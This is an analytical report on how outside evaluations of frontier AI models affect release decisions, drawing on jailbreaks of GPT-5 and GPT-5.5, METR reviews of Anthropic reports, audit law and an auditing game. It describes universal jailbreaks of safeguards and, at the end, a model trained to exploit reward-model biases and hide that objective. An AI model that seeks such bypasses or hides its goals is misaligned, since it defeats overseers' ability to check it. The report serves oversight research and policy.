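It's hard to know how much credit Apollo deserves. If Anthropic had already planned the extra training, Apollo confirmed a known problem and perhaps changed nothing. But its advice may have persuaded Anthropic's managers to do more than they had intended.

Attacks on safeguards provide clearer cases, because a developer can't already be planning to fix a weakness it doesn't know about. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent and then in GPT-5. By September, it had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said it responded by fixing software, enforcing its policies and improving the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. It made some of these changes before launch.

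The GPT-5 system card describes a jailbreak, discovered by the UK AI Security Institute, that got past every layer of protection and that OpenAI was still patching. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off enough warnings to get banned. That may be true, but it means OpenAI released GPT-5 with a known vulnerability and relied on detecting and banning attackers to cover it.

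Outside reviewers can also change how a developer tests a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune it to become highly capable in areas such as biology or hacking. Few outsiders could have repeated these expensive experiments, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the reviewers' advice led the company to change the final fine-tuning process. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

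### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI planned a public release in which the model would refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users but allow some from people OpenAI had vetted, so the safety of the release depended heavily on the safeguards.

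The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting around those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release, and that outside testing is of limited use if the company has no duty to listen. He accepted that the repaired safeguards might be robust and that monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts added protection, but he objected to OpenAI making the final decision.

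OpenAI acted on the institute's finding, so the evaluation wasn't a complete formality. Confirming that the new version blocked the known jailbreaks was also useful, but it didn't show how hard it would be to find a new one.

A fairly short retest could have provided some evidence of whether the repair worked. Suppose the repair had blocked only that one method, and the experts could still find another in six hours on average. If they found methods at a constant rate, the chance of finding none in 24 more hours would be e⁻⁴, or about 2%. A single six-hour success is a weak basis for estimating that rate, but 24 hours without success by the same team would have been fairly good evidence that the safeguards had improved. If the team had succeeded again, OpenAI would have known before launch that its repair was too narrow.

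### Reports rewritten after the release

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have visibly changed the reports. An effect on a release is much harder to find, partly because METR has often reviewed a report after the model was already in use.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before automating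 it completely.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had accumulated since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do the work required, and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field.

METR published two versions of this review, one covering the report as METR had received it and one taking account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the differences, and METR advised readers to use the original. Publishing both is good practice, because readers who saw only the updated version could have thought that Anthropic's first attempt was better than it was, and would have had less evidence of what the review achieved.

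In March, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

Some effects of a review never appear in the developer's report. In the 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about whether its training methods could make models' written reasoning harder to monitor reliably. Finding this may have done more good than correcting a paragraph of the report, but the public knows about it only because METR mentioned it.

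### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The August 2026 risk report led to a more important disagreement. METR thought the public version understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating, and Anthropic later declared that it had met the relevant threshold in its safety policy. The evidence doesn't establish that METR's criticism caused the declaration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold. The first is to have a model that can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, making two years' normal progress in one year. The second also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that further acceleration seem likely if the trend continues.

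In its stock market filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its criticism on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a second amendment that it had met the threshold.

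Anthropic said it based its November declaration on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR had criticised the August report's account of past acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, although METR considered it plausible that it had. Anthropic therefore didn't need to accept METR's criticism to make the declaration.

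The dates don't rule out METR's influence either. METR had been collecting information and interviewing Anthropic's researchers since 12 August, according to Brinsa, so its questions could have affected the company's thinking long before publication. New internal results, forecasts or legal advice about the share sale could also explain the change. Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

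Outsiders may reasonably disagree about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote on 6 November that, in her personal view, it already had. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted report.

The declaration's effect on releases is also unclear. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and better internal testing of its safeguards. These measures could be valuable, but none commits Anthropic to delaying a model. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

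| Outside finding | What the developer did | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 | Released a later version | Model changed, but Apollo's influence is unclear |
| AI Security Institute broke safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Repaired weaknesses, with one repair unfinished at GPT-5's launch | Safeguards changed |
| Reviewers criticised the gpt-oss tests | Changed the fine-tuning process and answered the recommendations | Tests changed |
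| AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards | Reported a repair that the institute could not verify | Safeguards changed |
| METR criticised the February 2026 report | Was expected to revise the report | Report reworded, with the model already in use |
| METR criticised the August 2026 report | Declared the threshold met, on grounds of future models and overall progress | No clear effect on a release |

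Many other evaluations have no visible effect on the release decision. For example, METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 produced no finding that clearly justified a delay.

### Why the public record isn't enough

The public record doesn't show some of the influence that evaluators have. An evaluator may mention a problem in a meeting, and an engineer may fix it without anyone writing about it. A developer may also delay a launch before announcing a date, so outsiders can't tell that it was delayed.

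Developers can also give evaluators too much credit. Crediting an independent expert makes a routine fix look like evidence of a strong safety process, and evaluators who want to show donors that their work matters have little reason to object. An outside test listed by METR found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), but that timing alone doesn't show how much the test contributed.

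Voluntary reports have a similar weakness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure of alarming information, but his favourable judgement depended on assuming that the company was not silently leaving out the worst of it.

For a better record, the developer would write down the planned release date, the version and its safeguards, the flaws it already knew about, and the fixes it intended to make before the evaluator reported anything. It could give this record to an independent organisation or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that others could later use to check whether the text had changed. The evaluator would then date each finding, and the developer each response.

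The people responsible for the release would also record a provisional decision before reading the evaluation and a final one afterwards. If they changed "release on Tuesday" to "release after the jailbreak is fixed and retested", outsiders would have good evidence that the finding affected the decision.

In an invented example, a developer receives 30 adverse findings over several years and makes changes after 22 of them. Its earlier plans show that it already intended to make 12 of those changes. The other 18 findings could have changed its plans, and ten of them (56%) did. This is an estimate of the chance that a reported flaw changes the decision, which is the last factor in the formula for constraint. Counting all 22 changes would have given 73% of the 30 findings.

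The record could still omit problems that the developer fixed because it knew the evaluator was coming. Informal conversations could also influence the provisional decision before anyone wrote it down. Even so, the record would be much more informative than a sentence in a system card thanking external experts for their feedback.

### Ways to connect a finding to a decision

#### Thresholds fixed before testing

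A threshold is a result that both sides agree beforehand would be bad enough to require action. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI had made them about 12 times faster at their work, while METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast. Whether a threshold for research acceleration is crossed could therefore depend on which of these quantities it uses.

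Cotra shows why such different figures can both be roughly right. Researchers' ideas and computing power both improve AI models, so doubling overall progress might require ideas to improve models two to three times as fast. In her simple model, researchers and the computing power for their experiments matter equally:

rate of new ideas ∝ √(research labour × computing power)

If computing power doesn't change, producing ideas two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labour. Good ideas also become harder to find, so sustaining that pace could take about ten times as much labour. These figures are rough, but they show why an agreement needs more precise wording than "AI doubles research".

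A developer can make a threshold useless by changing it after seeing the result. NASA did something similar before the *Challenger* disaster. In July 1985, after a rocket booster's seals were seriously damaged, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. A manager then waived the constraint before every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last in January 1986, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

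AI developers also write and revise their own safety policies. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats its security standard had to cover, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Either change may be sensible, since nobody can write a perfect threshold years in advance. But developers should hold each model to the version in force when its testing began.

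#### A required written response

A less demanding rule would require the developer to answer each finding in writing before release, saying either what it will change, by when and who is responsible, or why it disagrees. OpenAI's response to the gpt-oss reviewers was a good voluntary example. METR also published a summary of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

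The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but can't order airlines or the aviation regulator to do anything. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, however, the department must reply within 90 days and say whether it will adopt all, part or none of it. The board then publishes whether it considers the response acceptable. An AI developer would find it harder to ignore an evaluator who had the right to publish a similar judgement of the developer's response.

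A developer's response to an evaluator's findings can become boilerplate. British listed companies must follow the corporate governance code or explain why they haven't. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) found that these explanations were often standard and uninformative. An AI developer could likewise answer every objection with "We take this finding seriously and continue to improve our safeguards." The agreement should require a decision on each recommendation and let the evaluator reject an answer that doesn't address it.

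#### A waiting period

A waiting period before launch gives the developer time to act on bad findings. Ten working days might be enough for managers to read a report, fix a small problem and ask the evaluator to check the fix. The developer shouldn't use those days to finish tests that the evaluator had too little time to run.

The developer can undermine a waiting period before release by starting it when the evaluator reports on an early version, then releasing a model with different training or safeguards. It can also deploy the model throughout the company during the wait, which matters if the finding concerns internal use. A publicly announced launch date makes a delay more embarrassing, so managers may use the waiting period to prepare for the launch instead of reconsidering it.

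The period should therefore start when the decision-makers receive a report on the final checkpoint and its intended safeguards. If the developer makes an important repair, the evaluator should retest the repaired part before release. A one-line correction needn't restart the period, but the contract should specify which changes do. A rule like this would have required OpenAI to wait for the AI Security Institute to test GPT-5.5's final safeguards before releasing the model.

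#### A board or regulator that can refuse

A company can give the power to stop a launch to someone other than the managers responsible for it. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee authority to delay a release until the committee's safety concerns were addressed. The committee can use this formal power well only if it gets the evaluator's findings directly and has enough time to understand them.

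A board may have the legal power to make a decision but be unable to enforce it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, in a dispute that wasn't about an outside evaluation. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits outside ordinary management and helps choose directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. So an evaluator who sends the trust an adverse finding can't assume that it is able or prepared to stop a release.

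A regulator with the legal power to refuse a release would be harder for a company to overrule. Its review could still become a formality if it accepted the developer's summary without examining the evidence, or if political leaders expected it to approve every domestic company's model.

The burden of proof matters as much as formal power over the release. The night before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Some participants later told the commission investigating the accident that they had felt they were being asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. An AI evaluator with an inconclusive result could face the same pressure, so the evaluator and the developer should agree beforehand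 on what happens if nobody can prove the model safe or unsafe.

### A worked rule with an uncertain result

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was close to the threshold and very uncertain. According to Brinsa, METR's main benchmark analysis put recent progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a contract set the limit at a factor of 2, the estimate would fall below the limit, but the interval would extend above it.

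Suppose a contract sets a limit of 2, and an evaluation gives a central estimate below 2 with an uncertainty interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the contract applies the limit only to the central estimate, the developer can go ahead. If it requires action whenever the top of the interval reaches 2, the developer has to act. If it requires action only when the whole interval is above 2, the developer doesn't have to act. Someone who could choose the rule after seeing the result could therefore justify either decision.

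The next table gives the chance that each rule would require action at three true rates of acceleration. It assumes that the error in the logarithm of the estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.16, which gives a 95% interval roughly as wide as METR's.

| True acceleration | Act if the estimate is at least 2 | Act if the top of the interval is at least 2 | Act only if the bottom is at least 2 |
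|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4% | 56% | Under 1% |
| 2.2 times | 72% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 times | 99% | Over 99% | 72% |

The third rule is dangerous, since it would miss an acceleration of 2.2 times in more than nine cases out of ten. The second would rarely miss it but would also cause a false alarm more than half the time when the true figure was 1.5. A sensible agreement could use both ends of the interval and require a less costly response when the result is unclear:

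- If the whole interval is below 2, the developer may release its next model on the planned conditions.
- If the interval includes 2, the developer may not release a more capable model, inside the company or to the public, for 20 working days. During that time, the evaluator collects more evidence. If the new interval still includes 2, the developer has to act as if it had crossed the limit.
- If the whole interval is at or above 2, the developer may not release a more capable model until it has put the agreed safeguards in place and the evaluator has checked them.

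METR's interval includes 2, so this rule would require the 20-day delay and more evidence. If a hypothetical second analysis gave 1.7 with an interval from 1.5 to 1.9, the developer could then go ahead with the release. If it gave 1.9 with an interval from 1.6 to 2.3, the developer would first need the safeguards. These consequences would be clear before anyone knew the results, and the developer would have a good reason to provide data that made the estimate more precise.

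The contract has to specify the method of analysis as well as the limit. METR's interval covered uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of models, and its alternative analyses gave a wider range of results. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Both sides should therefore agree on the index, the models, the baseline period and the main analysis before testing begins, so that the developer can't later pick whichever analysis allows the launch. The evaluator can still publish other analyses.

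## What happens when audits are compulsory

A law can bind developers that would not agree to sign a contract like this. But since New York City began requiring independent audits of hiring software in 2023, few audits have been made public and the city has done very little to enforce the requirement.

### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties for employers that use such a tool: hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

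The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, unless that breaks another law.

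Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human judgement. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. The city first proposed to cover most such tools, according to the accountants' society NYSSCPA (2024). The society also quotes the researcher Jacob Metcalf, who says employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether they are covered.

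#### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study Metcalf co-wrote, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Some had no openings in New York at the time, but the rates were only slightly higher among the 267 that did, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

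The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a lawful absence from an unlawful one. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently. But a later search by Gerchick et al. (2025), which was not limited to such companies, looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, with audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

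The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted a report with two ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the students began searching.

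Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination. If posting one added five percentage points to the risk of a $4 million case, the expected cost would be $200,000. The maximum fine for leaving it unposted is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Hiding the audit would then be cheaper unless the chance of a full year's fine were above about 37%.

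#### Why the city found so little

The real chance of a fine was far lower. By September 2024 the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints, but rejected candidates seldom know that software played a part. The State Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

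The Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement in December 2025. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. If all 17 were real, the department's detection rate was about 6%, lower than that of most of the journal reviewers described earlier. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

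Even diligent inspectors would have seen only the audits that employers chose to post, and those audits were limited too. Most employers lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's code or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

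The law did have some effect. Columbia News Service found employers that had stopped using the tools, and one company told the Cornell researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether this reduced discrimination, because the law doesn't require audits of the human recruiters who took over. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

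### Two approvals that failed

New York's law sets no standard that an audited system must meet. Medical devices and aircraft must meet one, and manufacturers can't sell them without approval. The approval process can still fail if the approver checks the wrong things or leaves too much of the work to the manufacturer.

#### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, private certifiers approve high-risk medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's design documents and quality system. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

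TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV announced every visit, never examined the business records and never had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from TÜV. The fraud ended in March 2010, when French regulators inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

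Eight more announced visits would probably have found nothing either. But PIP's purchase records could have shown that it was buying too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it sold. The court ruled that EU law had not required certifiers to check records, test devices or arrive unannounced unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. Under EU rules that took effect the same year, certifiers must make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test a sample of devices.

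A dishonest AI developer could submit one version of a model and deploy another, or run its monitoring properly only while evaluators are on site. An evaluator can guard against this by checking that the deployed model matches the one it tested and by requesting monitoring logs from randomly chosen dates.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration has to approve every new airliner, but it lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the work on its behalf. It delegated a large part of the 737 MAX's approval to Boeing staff. The aircraft entered service in 2017, and two crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

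In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, raising the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

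Boeing's authorised employees had to represent the regulator, the FAA, while working for the company that wanted its approval. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by a congressional committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA could legally refuse approval, but it could hardly do so because of a danger it didn't understand.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and to assign its own advisers to them. The FAA can't delegate work on new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, and managers who interfere with the authorised employees face penalties. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do so again, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing the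 certificates in the other weeks.

Some delegation is unavoidable in AI too, because developers run far more tests than any outsider could repeat. The 737 MAX case is a reason for evaluators to test the newest and most dangerous features themselves and to insist on being told about changes. Giving a model new tools after the evaluation is similar to what Boeing did when it strengthened MCAS after the first safety analysis.

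### What the law requires of frontier developers

Lawmakers have written several rules for the most powerful AI models since 2024. The European rules come closest to requiring an outside evaluation, while California and New York mainly require disclosure.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses one. The Act doesn't require the evaluator to be independent. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

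A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The code has two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, with regard to the risk in question.
- The developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

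Both exceptions are sensible, because repeating every test for a trivial update would waste scarce evaluators' time and suitable experts may not be available. But in both cases the developer makes the first judgement, much as New York's employers do, and it has an incentive to conclude that a new model resembles an old one or that nobody suitable applied. The code is also vague about what counts as "appropriate" access, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed access levels for it.

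Unlike in New York, a regulator receives the developer's reasoning. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. If they skipped an external evaluation, the report includes their reasons. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the EU, a developer can release a model without outside approval and decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. After release, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the private evaluators has this power, but the public may already have been using the model for weeks by the time the Commission acts.

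#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require any involvement. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

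SB 53 may still give evaluations some force, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer has promised in its framework to delay a release after certain findings, breaking that promise is illegal. However, the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

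New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text largely follows SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition.

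Neither state's law requires state approval or an outside evaluation before a release. Both laws define whom they cover more clearly than Local Law 144 does, because computing power and revenue are much harder to dispute than how heavily a recruiter weighed a score.

There is no federal equivalent. In late September 2026, President Trump still opposed legislation and Congress was at an impasse, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Other states were focusing on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

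### What developers have agreed to voluntarily

The federal government has relied on agreements instead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let government staff test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards reduced or removed. The centre said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The agreements give the centre access to dangerous models and to people who understand them, but no power to stop a release.

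In June, Trump ordered officials to prepare a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models by 1 August. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Officials finished on time, according to Semafor, which expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not made the framework public. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a developer has followed it.

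The centre's independence has also come into question. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it is part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House negotiates with developers and promotes the American AI industry, so it could have political reasons to prefer a mild report, though the request may only be meant to keep the president's advisers informed.

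#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator who checks this independently, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed.

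This structure is reasonable, and having the auditor report directly to the board committee is especially useful because managers who want to launch a model can't filter the findings. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, without naming any members.

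The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
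| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

Four weeks is very little time to find a good auditor and negotiate access, so some companies will probably name an organisation they already work with. Companies may also sign the auditor's contract a month before the minimum standards exist, although an auditor would normally check compliance with those standards. Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit that takes years.

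The companies choose and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the question is fair because nobody has announced a minimum qualification for auditors.

#### Who can refuse a release

| Arrangement | Is an outside evaluation required? | Who can stop a release? |
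|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer beforehand, and the Commission once the model is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | No, only disclosure | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, only disclosure | The developer |
| US government testing agreements | The developer agrees to testing | The developer |
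| White House Accord | The developer promises to hire an auditor | The developer, possibly through its board committee |

### Should outside evaluations be compulsory?

The main argument for a mandate is that the developers most in need of scrutiny are the least likely to volunteer for it. Those that do volunteer can also withdraw, as the four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot were free to do. In May, when the White House was considering a larger role in testing models, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, called it a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The companies agreed to a self-regulatory accord four months later.

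A mandate would also put cautious developers at less of a disadvantage. A developer that voluntarily waits four weeks for an evaluation may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If both have to wait, neither gains much by skipping the evaluation. Developers could then accept tougher evaluations than they would choose on their own, and an evaluator would no longer risk losing access by publishing an adverse finding.

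The case for caution is that a law can require an evaluation without making it informative. The AI Security Institute thought the science of evaluation was too immature to certify a model as safe. If a law required a certificate anyway, evaluators would have to base it on whatever they could measure, and the public might trust it more than it deserved. Tests written into law are also slow to change, so a test that was demanding in 2025 may be trivial for models released a year later. A developer could keep passing it while new dangers went unexamined.

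Gujarat's experience supports this worry. Environmental audits had been compulsory there for more than a decade, but the requirement had created a market for cheap reports, and the audits were still often false.

The shortage of evaluators is a weaker objection to compulsory audits if the mandate covers only the leading developers. Suppose six companies each release four major models a year, and five people spend four weeks testing each model for each of four kinds of risk. That is 1,920 person-weeks a year, or full-time work for about 44 people. Finding 44 specialists whom developers haven't already hired would be hard but possible, especially with compulsory fees to pay them. Local Law 144 potentially covers every employer in New York that uses hiring software. A law that similarly covered every company that uses AI would need far more auditors, and they would probably be worse.

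Much of the disagreement goes away if lawmakers separate a duty to admit evaluators from a duty to obtain a certificate. Even before evaluation methods are mature, a law can require developers to let qualified outsiders in, give them records, protect employees who talk to them and answer their findings in writing. An inspector with the right to look could have discovered PIP's invoices and the changes to MCAS without any new science.

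Requiring developers to pass an evaluation before release is riskier while the tests are unreliable. As an intermediate step, lawmakers could let a regulator delay a release for a limited time, say 30 days, when an evaluator reports serious evidence of danger or says that the developer withheld what the evaluator needed. A mistaken delay would cost the developer a month of sales, which is substantial but bearable. Before lawmakers make release depend on an evaluator's approval, they need evidence that the evaluator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

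## Testing the evaluators and reading a clean report

To learn whether an evaluator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, someone has to give it models whose flaws are already known. Researchers do this in auditing games, where a red team trains a hidden flaw into one or more models and a blue team tries to find it.

### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed the method for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this objective. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence that access made the difference. But when Anthropic researchers later rebuilt the model from a publicly available one, simple methods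 that relied only on its answers also failed to uncover the objective.

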